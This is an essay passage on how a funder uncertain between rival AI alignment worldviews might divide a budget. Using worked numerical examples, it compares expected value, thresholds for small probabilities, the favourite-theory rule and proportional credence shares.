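The idea of ignoring small probabilities goes back at least to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. The simple form treats every outcome with a probability below some threshold as impossible. But almost any outcome divides into many less likely ones. A 50% chance of ten happy years is made up of tiny chances of each way those years could go, and if all of these fall below the threshold, the rule ignores the whole prospect. Beckstead and Thomas offer a better version, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and uses the extremes at either end only to break ties. Even in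 this version, creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with a probability just below the threshold is still no better than creating one with a probability just above it.

For the funder, the threshold may remove the wrong agenda. In the earlier illustration, the campaign lowered the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points if the hard-alignment view is right, and research lowered it by 0.09 points if the iterative view is right. Multiplying by the credences of 20% and 50% gives a 0.15% chance that the campaign prevents extinction and a 0.045% chance that research does. A threshold of 0.1% would therefore eliminate research and keep the campaign. A threshold above 0.15% would eliminate both and leave the money for resilience, but people routinely take precautions against much smaller risks, such as by wearing a seat belt.

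In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) rescale the values of ethical theories that have no common unit. They do this to make each theory's influence on a software agent's choices depend on the credence in that theory and not on the size of its numbers. They equalise the theories' average variance across all the situations the agent meets, so a theory can still have more influence in the situations where its stakes are highest.

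Ngo's example of a trip to Paris showed that equalising variance makes the result depend on how you divide the options. Equalising the range from worst to best avoids that problem, because listing an option twice doesn't change the range. But a single terrible option can then change the result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give an example in which a grantmaker is unsure whether animals count morally.

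| Proposal | Value if animals count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a local disease | 15 | 9 |
| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose the grantmaker has equal credence in the two views. Without the rat experiment, both columns have a range of 10, so no rescaling is necessary and eradicating the disease has the highest average. The rat experiment stretches the first column's range to 70. Rescaling then shrinks the differences between the other proposals in that column to a seventh of their size, and cash beats eradicating the disease, even though nobody would fund the rat experiment itself. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest measuring the spread only across options that no other option beats on every view, which solves this case. It doesn't solve Ngo's case, because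 several versions of a good trip would all remain on the list.

Rescaling also works poorly for disagreements about facts. Suppose a doctor thinks a patient's chest pain is 80% likely to be indigestion and 20% likely to be a heart attack. If the doctor gives the two diagnoses equal ranges, leaving indigestion untreated counts as being as bad as missing a heart attack, so the doctor treats the more likely indigestion and sends the patient home with antacids. In the worked example, rescaling would similarly discard the funder's estimates of what each agenda could achieve and give the money to research.

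In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) keep the original scale but use a different kind of average to combine the numbers. Their example is a firefighting robot with time to enter only one of two rooms. It can see one collapsed person in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. The robot has 99% credence in a theory that maximises the expected number of lives saved, and 1% in a theory that makes saving a visible victim close to an absolute duty.

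| Room | Theory with 99% credence | Theory with 1% credence | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under the weighted average, the robot goes right, against the theory it is almost sure of. Szabo and colleagues call a rule *k*-fanatical if, whatever theories and options you start with, you could add theories with a total credence of *k* or less that would decide the ranking alone. They prove that the weighted average is *k*-fanatical for every *k* between 0 and 0.5. The rule of choosing the option with the best worst case is too. The weighted median, which takes the middle evaluation after weighting by credence, isn't fanatical for any *k* in that range. A trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest evaluations up to a chosen share of the total credence, falls between these. Added theories can decide its ranking alone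 if their combined credence is above that share, but not otherwise.

The median achieves this by largely ignoring stakes. Once a theory has more than half the credence, no other theory has any influence. If the funder's credence in the iterative view rose from 50% to 51%, the median would give research the whole budget whether the hard-alignment stakes were 100 or 100 billion. Szabo and colleagues admit that this may be a serious drawback and prefer moderate trimming. For the funder, trimming 10% from each end would do nothing, since all three worldviews have more credence than that. To remove the hard-alignment view's estimate of the campaign, the funder would have to trim at least 20%, and so treat a one-in-five chance as an outlier.

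### Why a credence of 20% is different

With proportional returns, the campaign has the higher expected value if the credence in the hard-alignment view multiplied by its stakes is more than 5, the expected value of research. At stakes of 100, this requires a credence above 5%. (The earlier figure of 5.9% was higher because it let the other credences rise as this one fell.) If the stakes were 1,000 times larger, any credence above 0.005% would be enough, and the worry about fanaticism would be real.

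The funder's credence is 20%, four times what the campaign needs. Even people who ignore tiny probabilities would take that one into account, and you don't have to accept Pascal's mugging to think that a one-in-five chance of being right can justify a large bet. So a funder can reject fanaticism and still let the hard-alignment view decide. Someone who dislikes this result needs a different objection, such as that the stakes of 100 are too high.

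If both views put the same value on preventing extinction, the campaign can beat research only by reducing the risk by more. The table again assumes that research lowers the risk by 0.09 percentage points if the iterative view is right, and keeps research's expected value at 5. It shows what the campaign would have to achieve at different credences, including the ceilings that follow from the 2026 experts' estimate of AI risk (2.2%) and the 2023 sceptics' (0.13%).

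| Credence in the hard-alignment view | Stakes it needs to win | Fall in risk the campaign must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 0.2 percentage points |
| 2.2% | 227 | 2 points |
| 0.13% | about 3,800 | 35 points |
| 0.005% | 100,000 | 900 points |

The last row is impossible, because a risk can't fall by more than 100 percentage points. Even a campaign certain to eliminate a 95% risk would have a lower expected value than research if the funder's credence in the hard-alignment view were below about 0.05%. The premise that stakes have no limit is therefore false here. It may be true of moral theories, which can differ without limit about how much something is worth, but these two worldviews differ about how to achieve the same thing.

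The limit disappears if a worldview also raises the value of what is at risk, for example by predicting a future with a trillion times as many people. But a funder who thinks such a future is possible can usually count that possibility under the iterative view too, which leaves the ratio between the two views' stakes unchanged.

### When large claims buy influence

The funder needs a source for these estimates, and the people who know most about an agenda usually work on it. If the funder maximises expected value, they gain by making its stakes look large. In the worked example, resilience gets nothing, but if a supporter persuades the funder that its stakes are 67 instead of 1, it takes the whole budget. Supporters of the campaign can then win the budget back by raising their own figure. Diminishing returns weaken this incentive but don't remove it. With logarithmic returns, a tenfold exaggeration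 would raise resilience's share from about 1% to about 11%.

Advocates can exaggerate the stakes without being dishonest. People tend to work on whatever they think matters most, so the advocates of any agenda will include many who have overestimated its importance. Experience won't necessarily correct them. Failed predictions can lower the funder's credence in a worldview, but if the worldview turns out to be wrong, nobody finds out whether its advocates estimated the stakes accurately.

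Ecoffet and Lehman met a similar problem with their software agents. In one of their designs, each ethical theory has a fixed budget of votes to spend across a series of decisions. A theory that only slightly prefers one action may spend its whole budget on it, so its votes no longer show how strong its preference is. Because the theories were programs, Ecoffet and Lehman could solve this by calculating the strength of each theory's preferences directly instead of letting the theories choose their own votes. A funder who asks MIRI how much a halt campaign would achieve can't check the answer this way.

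One defence is to give larger claims less credence. If a claim ten times as large gets a tenth of the credence, its expected value stays the same and exaggerating gains nothing. This also deals with the mugger, whose promises become less believable at least as fast as they grow. But it would be a bad general policy, because some large numbers come with good evidence. Anyone can check roughly how many insects there are, and Heiyau has no reason to doubt the count just because it is high.

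The same distinction helps with the campaign. MIRI isn't exaggerating when it says extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the funder shouldn't discount that number as an exaggeration. The doubtful number is the chance that $100 million of campaigning would win a treaty that works. The funder could ask people who know about arms control and have no stake in the grant to estimate that chance, before telling them how high it must be to justify funding the campaign.

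## Acting on the single most credible worldview

The favourite-theory rule does not take stakes into account. An option is acceptable if some worldview permits it and the chooser has at least as much credence in that worldview as in any other. In the worked example, the iterative view has the most credence at 50%, so empirical research gets the whole $100 million. Raising the hard-alignment stakes from 100 to 100 billion would not change this allocation.

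The money needn't all go to one project. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* notes that if projects have diminishing returns, a funder acting on the favourite worldview does best by spreading the money over several of them. The funder might therefore pay for interpretability, monitoring and better training methods, all chosen on the iterative view. But Rethink Priorities also objects that uncertainty makes no real difference under this rule. For example, a funder with credences of 34%, 33% and 33% acts just as if they were certain of the 34% view.

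### The case for ignoring stakes

The philosophers Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended the rule in a 2014 paper, mainly because it doesn't require comparing values across moral theories. Suppose you have 51% credence in one theory and 49% in another. An act is worth 5 on the first theory and 1 on the second, while the alternative is worth 4 on both. Most people would choose the alternative, since it gives up one unit on the first theory to gain three on the second. That reasoning assumes the two theories use the same unit. If the choice of unit is arbitrary, you could multiply the first theory's numbers by ten, and the alternative would then give up ten units to gain three.

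Gustafsson and Torpman also argued that the rule protects you from value pumps, which are series of trades that each look like an improvement but together leave you worse off. Someone who always follows one theory with a consistent ranking can't be value-pumped.

Their full version covers ties. If your favourite theory permits every option, your next favourite decides. If two theories tie for the highest credence, you may follow either, except the one you violated most recently. MacAskill and colleagues show that this exception is necessary, because without it someone evenly split between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view could sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday.

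### Meat, salad and a blind corner

In the earlier example, someone deciding whether to eat meat has 60% credence that it is harmless and 40% that it is gravely wrong. Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and Dealing* uses a similar choice between meat and salad to introduce expected choiceworthiness.

In the easiest version of the case, both dishes are permissible if meat is harmless. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* points out that the vegetarian dish is then permissible whichever view is right, which you can see without comparing values across the views. It objects that the favourite-theory rule would still have you eat the meat. Gustafsson and Torpman's full version of the rule avoids this because your favourite view permits both dishes, so you use the other view to choose between them.

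But that only works if your favourite view is exactly neutral. Say you enjoy the meat slightly more, and that this makes it the better choice by 1 unit if it is harmless. If it is gravely wrong, eating it is 100 units worse than abstaining. The expected value of eating it, compared with abstaining, is

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4.

Abstaining from meat has the higher expected value whenever the wrong of eating it is more than one and a half times as large as the extra pleasure, but under the favourite-theory rule you eat it no matter how large the wrong is.

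A defender's objection that this calculation puts a pleasant dinner and a grave wrong on one scale is weak here, because two people can agree about how much a dinner matters and disagree only about the animal. It is weaker still for disagreements about facts. *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* describes Julia, who is driving towards a blind corner and thinks there is a 20% chance that someone is crossing the road behind it. Speeding is worth 15 if the road is clear and −20 if it isn't, and driving slowly is worth 10 either way. Driving slowly therefore has the higher expected value, 10 compared with 8, but Julia would speed if she acted only on the most likely state of the road.

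The funder's position is much more like Julia's than like that of someone torn between two moral theories, so Gustafsson and Torpman's reason for ignoring stakes mostly doesn't apply.

A variant by the philosopher Christian Tarsney partly allows for this. You group the theories whose values you can compare, average them within each group, and act on the group with the most credence. If the funder's three worldviews share a scale, they form a single group with 100% of the credence, and the halt campaign gets all the money, just as it does when the funder maximises expected value.

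The original rule also rejects good compromises. MacAskill and colleagues describe Rebecca, who is unsure whether a good life consists of pleasure or of self-realisation. She could pursue only one of them, or choose a life with nearly the maximum of both. The rule never recommends the mixed life, because each theory ranks another option slightly higher. Similarly, suppose a project to monitor AI hardware would do 9 units of good if the iterative view is right and 90 if the hard-alignment view is. A funder following the iterative view would reject it for research that would do 10 units of good if that view is right and none if the hard-alignment view is.

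### Gustafsson's second thoughts

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, turned against the rule because of a problem that doesn't depend on comparing stakes. His example uses two abstract moral theories, but it also works for a funder with equal credence in the hard-alignment and iterative views. A forthcoming report will raise the funder's credence in one of them to 60%, but the funder doesn't know which. The funder must then choose between two projects. One is worth 5 on the view the report supports and 1 on the other view. The other is a joint project worth 4 on both views.

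Under the favourite-theory rule, the funder always turns down the joint project. Suppose the iterative view is in fact right. There is then a 60% chance that the report supports it, so the expected value of following the rule is

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

Always choosing the joint project would give 4. The numbers are the same if the hard-alignment view is right. So the funder knows before reading the report that following the rule gives a worse expected result whichever view is true. Each sum uses only one view's values, so a defender of the rule can't blame the problem on a comparison between views.

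The available projects depend on what the report concludes, which may seem odd. Gustafsson also gives a longer example in which an unrelated chance event determines the options. With the same shift to 60%, following the rule has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for a plan that ignores the news.

The funder could try to avoid this problem by committing in advance to the joint project. Gustafsson replies that this means ignoring relevant evidence when it arrives, and that there is no good reason to let a plan settle every later choice because of when it was made. He shows that several other rules that avoid comparing values have the same problem, including those that rescale every theory to the same range or variance. Maximising expected value avoids it as long as the exchange rate between theories stays fixed, even if the rate is arbitrary. He therefore concludes that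 maximising expected value may still be the best approach to moral uncertainty. This conclusion is easier to accept for the alignment worldviews, which mostly share a scale.

### How many worldviews are there?

The rule's answer can also change when the funder merely describes the same beliefs in more detail. Suppose the funder divides the iterative view into two variants, one in which researchers will make AI safe mainly by understanding what happens inside models, and another in which they will do it mainly by monitoring what models do. The funder has 26% credence in the first variant and 24% in the second. The normal-technology view, at 30%, is now the most credible, so all $100 million moves from research to resilience.

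If the funder went on to split the iterative view into three variants of about 17% each and the normal-technology view into two of 15%, the hard-alignment view would win with 20%. Any of the agendas can therefore receive the whole budget, depending on how the funder divides the views, without any new evidence about AI. Supporters of one view would also gain by pointing out distinctions within the others. By contrast, splitting the iterative view doesn't change the expected value of research, because 0.26 × 10 + 0.24 × 10 equals 0.5 × 10.

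Gustafsson and Torpman proposed treating two theories as versions of the same theory if and only if you are certain that you will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues object that this test divides theories too finely. They imagine someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism. She is unsure how much extra weight to give the badly off, so her 98% is spread over 98 versions of prioritarianism with 1% each. These versions differ in a few rare cases, so the test counts them separately. Utilitarianism then becomes the theory she finds most credible, and she must follow it even when all 98 versions of prioritarianism oppose it.

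Gustafsson thinks this objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that you should do whatever is most likely to be right, which would let the credences of the 98 versions add up. But that rule is vulnerable to value pumps. For example, suppose three worldviews each have a third of the credence and rank the agendas as follows.

| Worldview | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Campaign | Research | Resilience |
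| B | Research | Resilience | Campaign |
| C | Resilience | Campaign | Research |

The campaign is probably better than research, because A and C both rank it higher. Research is probably better than resilience, and resilience is probably better than the campaign. A funder who pays a small fee for each switch to a probably better option could keep cycling through the three until the money runs out.

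The other idea is that the 98 versions obviously belong together. Gustafsson replies that if they do, there must be a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and the favourite-theory rule can use it.

It is hard to see what that grouping would be for alignment. Hubinger worries about extinction but does the kind of research that the iterative view favours. He belongs with Barak if the funder groups people by the work they recommend, and perhaps closer to Soares if the funder groups them by how much danger they expect. Gustafsson and Torpman's test doesn't help either. Anyone who funds alignment research will eventually have to choose between an interpretability project and a monitoring project, so the test counts the two variants of the iterative view as separate worldviews. The test would also penalise camps for working out their ideas in detail. It would split a camp whose hundreds of researchers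 produce many detailed proposals that conflict somewhere, but not a vague view with one recommendation.

Gustafsson suggests that a bias against such theories may be deserved, because a theory is less plausible if it contains an arbitrary element, such as an exact amount of extra weight for the badly off. That may be fair for moral theories, but it doesn't apply to uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2029 or 2034, because the date is a fact that nobody knows yet.

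### Why specialise in one worldview

Ngo's argument for developing one worldview you understand well applies more strongly to a researcher than to a funder, who can hire specialists of every kind. Someone who knows the iterative view well can tell a promising interpretability project from a poor one, but may not know which treaty proposals governments would accept.

Learning an agenda also takes time. Suppose each agenda takes two years to learn and a researcher has ten years to work. Spending all ten on one agenda leaves eight productive years. Dividing them into five, two and three years, in line with the credences in the worked example, leaves three, zero and one productive years, or four in total.

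This is a strong argument for choosing one agenda, but it doesn't show which one. A person could also specialise in the campaign because it has the highest expected value. The argument supports the favourite-theory rule only if people do their best work on the worldview they find most credible. That is often plausible, since they have usually spent the most time thinking about it. But in the worked example, the campaign has four times the expected value of research, so a researcher would have to be more than four times as effective at research as at campaigning for research to be the better choice.

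### What one person should do and what a field needs

If researchers favour different worldviews and each acts on their own favourite, the field works on several agendas even though no individual divides their time. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gave the best-known model of this in a 1990 paper, *The Division of Cognitive Labor*. He imagined a community of scientists with two methods for finding the structure of a molecule. If everyone chooses the method that looks more promising, the last few to join add very little and would do more good by trying the other.

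In Kitcher's model, the chance that a method succeeds depends on how many people work on it. To apply this to the worked example, suppose there are ten researchers. If a worldview is right, *n* people working on its agenda have an *n*/(*n* + 2) chance of success. One person has a one in three chance, and eight have an 80% chance. If a worldview is wrong, its agenda achieves nothing. Only one worldview is right, so the field's overall chance of success is

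Σ *p*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ/(*n*ᵢ + 2),

where *p*ᵢ is the credence in worldview *i* and *n*ᵢ is the number of people on its agenda.

| Research | Campaign | Resilience | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 57% |
| 6 | 1 | 3 | 62% |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 64% |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 17% |

The best division of the ten researchers is five, two and three. It matches the credences only because of the numbers in this example, and a different formula for success could give a different division. If all ten share the example's credences and follow the favourite-theory rule, they all do research and the field has a 42% chance of success. If five favour the first worldview, two the second and three the third, the same rule produces the best division without any planning.

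Kitcher also showed that ambition can spread researchers across agendas even when they agree about the odds. Suppose each researcher wants credit for a success, and everyone on the successful agenda is equally likely to get it. A crowded agenda is then less attractive because each person on it has a smaller chance of credit. With these numbers, the researchers settle at six, one and three, where nobody can improve their own chance of credit by switching. This split gives the field a 62% chance of success.

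A researcher who cares about the field's success should ask where one more person would help most. Suppose five people already do research, one campaigns and three work on resilience. A tenth person would add 1.8 percentage points to the chance of success by joining research, 3.3 by joining the campaign and 2 by joining the resilience work. The campaign is therefore the best choice, even for someone who thinks the hard-alignment view is the least likely of the three.

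If people following the favourite-theory rule defer to each other instead of acting on their own impressions, they may all end up with the same favourite, and the field would lose the benefit of having people spread across worldviews. Ngo adds that people who develop their own worldviews give everyone else more distinct ideas to draw on.

Fashion can also produce a poor division, even among people who never consciously defer. New researchers may adopt the views of whoever is hiring, or of the group that published the latest exciting result. In the model, the field has a 17% chance if a fashion for campaigning draws in all ten people. Opinions that differ by accident may not be in useful proportions either.

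Dividing people among agendas works badly when an agenda needs a critical mass. If no agenda can succeed with fewer than six people, the five, two and three division cannot succeed, while putting all ten on research still could. Dividing people can also do harm when one group's work damages another's. If a badly enforced halt would help careless developers take the lead, the researchers should not welcome a campaign for a halt just because it makes the field more varied.

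Dividing people among the three efforts also doesn't make up for ignoring the stakes. In the table, success is equally valuable whichever worldview is right. If success is worth 100 units on the hard-alignment view, 10 on the iterative view and 1 on the normal-technology view, the best division is seven people on the campaign, three on research and none on resilience. Its expected value is 18.6 units, compared with 13.8 for the split of five, two and three.

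A dominant funder that backs only its favourite worldview can undo the spread of effort. If one funder pays eight of the ten researchers and puts them all on research, the other two can raise the field's chance of success to at most 57%. A smaller funder may also add to a crowded field, because the worldview it finds most credible is often popular with other donors. In the earlier illustration, other donors already spent $150 million of their $200 million on empirical research, so adding this funder's $100 million would raise that share from 75% to 83%.

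## Giving each worldview a fixed share of the budget

The usual way to set budget shares is a principle that Kaczmarek and colleagues call Proportionality: if you have *x*% credence in a moral theory, you should use *x*% of your resources as that theory recommends. In the worked example, this gives the halt campaign $20 million, research $50 million and resilience $30 million.

The stakes don't affect a worldview's share. The campaign still gets $20 million if the hard-alignment stakes rise from 100 to 100 billion or fall to 1. A worldview with a credence of one in a million gets $100, however high its stakes. The rule therefore isn't fanatical, and advocates gain nothing by exaggerating what their agenda would achieve, though they can still gain by making their worldview sound more likely than it is.

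If returns are proportional, the split does 20 units of good if the hard-alignment view is right, 5 if the iterative view is right and 0.3 if the normal-technology view is right. Its expected value is

0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 6.59,

compared with 20 for giving everything to the campaign.

The rule also falls short when judged by the fraction of the possible good that the funder achieves. That fraction is 20%, 50% or 30%, depending on which worldview is right, with an expected value of 38%. The favourite-theory rule has an expected value of 50%, because it achieves everything if the iterative view is right. A funder who wants the best guarantee would split the money equally and achieve a third whichever view is right. Splitting by credence suits the risk-averse funder described earlier, who maximises the expected logarithm of the good done.

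### When expected value gives the same split

If each worldview values only its own agenda, a funder who maximises expected value gives each agenda a share proportional to (*p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ)^(1/η). Here *p*ᵢ is the credence, *v*ᵢ is the stakes and η sets how fast returns diminish. If η is 1 and all the stakes are equal, the shares are proportional to the credences, as under Proportionality. With equal stakes and η = 2, the shares are proportional to the square roots of the credences, or about 26%, 42% and 32%. With η = 1 and the stakes in the worked example, they are 79%, 20% and 1%.

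The two rules can also agree by coincidence. With η = 2, expected value gives a split of 20%, 50% and 30% if the stakes are in the ratio 2 to 5 to 3. But if the funder's credences then changed and the stakes didn't, the two rules would give different splits. They agree for all credences only if the stakes are equal and η = 1.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a case they call Torn Up. Jane plans to give away her fortune. On one moral theory, she should pay for deworming pills for children far away, and on another, she should support local soup kitchens. They think she should split the money according to her credences, and they suspect many people would agree. They then suppose that she has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second, and that on each theory a dollar to the recommended charity is worth five times as much as a dollar to the other charity. If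 she gives *d*% to deworming, her donations are worth 5*d* + (100 − *d*) on the first theory and *d* + 5(100 − *d*) on the second. Weighting these by her credences gives 260 + 0.8*d*, which is highest when she gives everything to deworming.

| Share to deworming | Value on first theory | Value on second theory | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 500 | 260 |
| 60% | 340 | 260 | 308 |
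| 100% | 500 | 100 | 340 |

Jane loses 32 units out of 340, or less than a tenth, by splitting 60/40. The funder in the worked example loses two-thirds of the expected value when it splits by credence. Jane's loss is smaller mainly because the two theories in Torn Up have equal stakes, so her case tests the intuition for splitting under conditions that favour it.

Kaczmarek and colleagues also find splitting attractive in Jane's case partly because neither charity helps or hinders the other, and because both theories treat the decision as unusually important for her. The funder can't be sure that its own options don't affect each other, since a badly enforced halt might undermine the research.

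In Torn Up, diminishing returns make the rules' allocations more similar. With logarithmic returns (η = 1), maximising expected value would give deworming 57% of the budget and the soup kitchens 43%. The split still isn't exactly 60/40, because each theory assigns some value to the other's charity.

Kaczmarek and colleagues object that expected value supports proportional splitting only by coincidence. Someone who trusts expected value more than the intuition about Jane can instead count this result against Proportionality. I find the intuition much weaker when the doubt is about facts.

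Suppose Jane only wants to save lives and doesn't know which charity saves five times as many per dollar. If the units in the table are lives, splitting the money saves 32 fewer lives in expectation, and her only benefit is knowing that some of it went to the better charity.

### Why Coefficient Giving divides its money

The best-known funder that divides its money among worldviews is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Its cofounder Holden Karnofsky made the case for doing so in *Worldview diversification* (2016), which recommended putting significant resources behind every worldview that the funder finds highly plausible but didn't specify how much each should get. Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Worldview Diversification*, comes closer to Proportionality because it says the organisation generally allocates resources by how credible or well supported it finds each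 worldview overall.

Coefficient Giving works with four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. Soares and Hubinger disagree about how to prevent a global catastrophe, so their dispute falls within the global catastrophic risk worldview. The budget shares given to the four worldviews therefore help decide how much money goes to catastrophic risks as a whole, not how to divide that money among rival views of alignment. A funder who wants to use Coefficient Giving's arguments to divide money among those views has to check whether the arguments still hold when the disagreement is mainly about facts.

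The argument for dividing the budget that Coefficient Giving finds most compelling is that worldviews may have no shared scale of value. It accepts that dividing the money will then fail to maximise impact by any single standard. This argument mostly doesn't apply to the alignment worldviews, which share a scale except where people disagree about standards of evidence. Even there, it doesn't show that each worldview's share should match the credence in it. A million dollars may achieve a great deal according to one worldview and very little according to another, so dividing the money in proportion to credence is only one of many possible compromises.

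Karnofsky also appealed to fairness. In his example, ten people with different values know that one of them will control all the money, but not which one. They might agree in advance that whoever gets it will share it equally. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk, at the level of spending he had in mind, ten times as much money does only about twice as much good. If a tenth of the money does 1 unit of good for a cause, then all of it does 2. Without the agreement, each person has a one in ten chance of 2 units for their own cause, an average of 0.2. With it, each gets 1 unit for certain. The agreement raises the average only if returns diminish, because with proportional returns all the money would do 10 units for one cause, and both arrangements would average 1 unit.

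Fairness is also an odd reason to fund a factual hypothesis, because a hypothesis has no claim to the money in the way that people with different values might. The fairness argument suits a fund that pools many donors' money better than it suits one uncertain funder, because the donors may reasonably expect some of the money to go where they would have sent it.

Diminishing returns are a good reason to spread money even when the worldviews disagree only about facts. In one of Karnofsky's examples, a funder chooses among ten worldviews, one of which looks five times as good as each of the others. He guesses that giving a worldview the whole budget does only twice as much good as giving it a tenth. Funding only the best worldview then does 5 × 2 = 10 units of good, while an equal split does 5 + 9 = 14. An unequal split does better still. His guess corresponds to an η of about 0.7, and the formula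 for expected value then gives the best worldview 53% and each of the others about 5%, which does 15.7 units. With the same η, the campaign in the worked example gets 88%, research 12% and resilience 0.2%. Diminishing returns therefore support spreading the money, but in amounts that depend on the stakes. Coefficient Giving agrees that this argument has less force when one worldview looks overwhelmingly stronger than the rest.

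It also argues that working on several worldviews keeps options open, because a funder that already has staff and contacts in an area can expand quickly if its beliefs change. In alignment, another incident like the Hugging Face attack could make a halt politically realistic within weeks, and a funder who knew nobody working on treaties would be slow to respond. However, the minimum amount of money needed to keep an option open has little to do with credence. MIRI's fundraising target for 2025 was $6 million, so the funder could probably stay in touch with work on a halt for much less than $20 million.

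Diversifying can also help a funder learn. Karnofsky worried that a funder that backs a single long shot might never see a success, even if the choice was sensible, and so couldn't tell whether its judgement was good. With ten very different long shots, it can reasonably hope for at least one success. A funder would learn less from backing three alignment agendas. A treaty campaign could fail for political reasons even if the hard-alignment view is right, and research could produce impressive results on today's models even if its methods would fail on stronger ones.

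Evidence can settle disagreements about facts, but Coefficient Giving thinks that more information can't resolve disagreements about values. It is therefore worth paying for evidence directly, as a commenter on Chappell's essay recommends for uncertainty between worldviews. The funder could fund experiments on whether safety methods developed on weaker models still work on stronger ones, since the hard-alignment and iterative views differ largely on that question. An expected-value calculation can include the benefits of learning and of keeping options open, so the funder doesn't need fixed shares to account for either.

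### Inconsistent exchange rates

Fixed shares can leave every worldview worse off than necessary. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considers a funder who gives each cause the same amount every year. The funder's choices imply an exchange rate between what the causes achieve. For example, if the funder buys 10 units of one good when the same money would have bought 2 units of another, the choice implies that 10 of the first are worth more than 2 of the second. If the funder's opportunities change the next year but the shares don't, the implied rate may contradict the earlier one.

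Suppose the last $1 million the funder gives each agenda would buy the following amounts of progress, each measured in that agenda's own units.

| | If spent on the campaign | If spent on research |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1 campaign unit | 3 research units |
| Year 2 | 4 campaign units | 2 research units |

The funder treats a campaign unit as worth at least 3 research units when it leaves $1 million with the campaign in year 1, but at most half a research unit when it leaves $1 million with research in year 2. Moving $1 million to research in year 1 and $1 million back to the campaign in year 2 would produce 3 more campaign units and 1 more research unit in total.

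The fixed shares produce less of both kinds of progress here, so a defender of shares can't excuse the inconsistency by saying that the two kinds have no true exchange rate. That defence is especially weak for alignment, where the funder can measure both kinds of progress by how much they reduce the risk of extinction.

Letting each worldview save its share would fix part of the problem. The campaign side could save $1 million in year 1 and gain 3 units without a trade. Getting the extra research as well would require the research side to borrow from the campaign side, which involves bargaining. Sempere accepts that trades could remove the flaw, but dislikes that the exchange rate would depend on factors such as each side's stubbornness. He would rather estimate how much good different grants do and compare them directly. He thinks better estimates would cost a foundation as large as Open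 Philanthropy less than $10 million, but admits that such estimates are still very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, which includes much of alignment.

Fixed shares also imply that the worldviews' best options are roughly comparable in value. With logarithmic returns, a funder who splits the money 20/50/30 acts as if the three worldviews had equal stakes, even though their stakes in the table are 100, 10 and 1. Ngo saw this as a merit in the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that giving a worldview even 1% of your resources already treats its top projects as, in a sense, comparable to those of other worldviews. One project can still be thousands of times better than another within a single worldview.

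Ngo's reason was that people who defer to a worldview usually don't understand it well enough to merge it with their own. This is a fair point about funders who can't check MIRI's estimate of what a campaign would achieve. They might do better to follow MIRI's advice with a limited sum than to base an expected value calculation on an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of 100. But a funder who has good evidence that one agenda would do far more than another ignores that evidence by using fixed shares.

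### Which worldviews get a share

Before dividing the money, the funder has to decide what counts as a worldview. Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, objected to the three worldviews he took Open Philanthropy to be using: a long-term view, a near-term view that includes animals, and a near-term view that covers only humans. He thought the humans-only view lacked a good philosophical basis. He suggested three groups instead: reducing suffering, reliably building up the world's capacities, and backing long shots with very high potential impact. These groups differ largely on empirical questions, such as how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value.

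Chappell expected his list to justify roughly the existing spending on global health. Shah disagreed, and thought a funder who wanted to build up the world's capacities should probably stop focusing on people in extreme poverty. Chappell didn't accept this, but the exchange shows that describing the worldviews differently could redirect a lot of money.

Proportional shares handle the splitting of a worldview better than the favourite-theory rule does. If the funder divides the iterative view into interpretability and monitoring variants, empirical research still gets $50 million in total. But the shares can change when the funder groups together people who would spend the money differently. Suppose that 15 points of the funder's 50% credence in the iterative view belong to a variant like Hubinger's, on which the danger is serious but research is still the best response. If the funder groups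 worldviews by how much danger they predict, those 15 points move to the hard-alignment view, and the campaign's share rises from $20 million to $35 million. The funder can avoid this by separating any two variants whose supporters would spend the money differently. Each agenda's share of the budget then equals the funder's credence that it is the best use of the money.

The funder also has to decide whether to divide only its own budget or all donors' combined spending. The table below adds the funder's $100 million to the $200 million that other donors spend in the earlier illustration.

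| | Campaign | Research | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other donors | $10m | $150m | $40m |
| Funder divides its own money by credence | $20m | $50m | $30m |
| Resulting share of all the money | 10% | 67% | 23% |
| Funder brings the total to 20/50/30 | $50m | $0 | $50m |

A funder who wants the whole field's spending to match these credences should therefore give nothing to research, even though the iterative view is the most credible. Chappell similarly argues in his 2026 essay that putting everything into a neglected cause may be the best way for one person to diversify society's spending. A commenter adds that this may apply even to Coefficient Giving, which directed more than $1 billion in 2025, or about 0.001% of the world's annual output.

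### Choices that cannot be split

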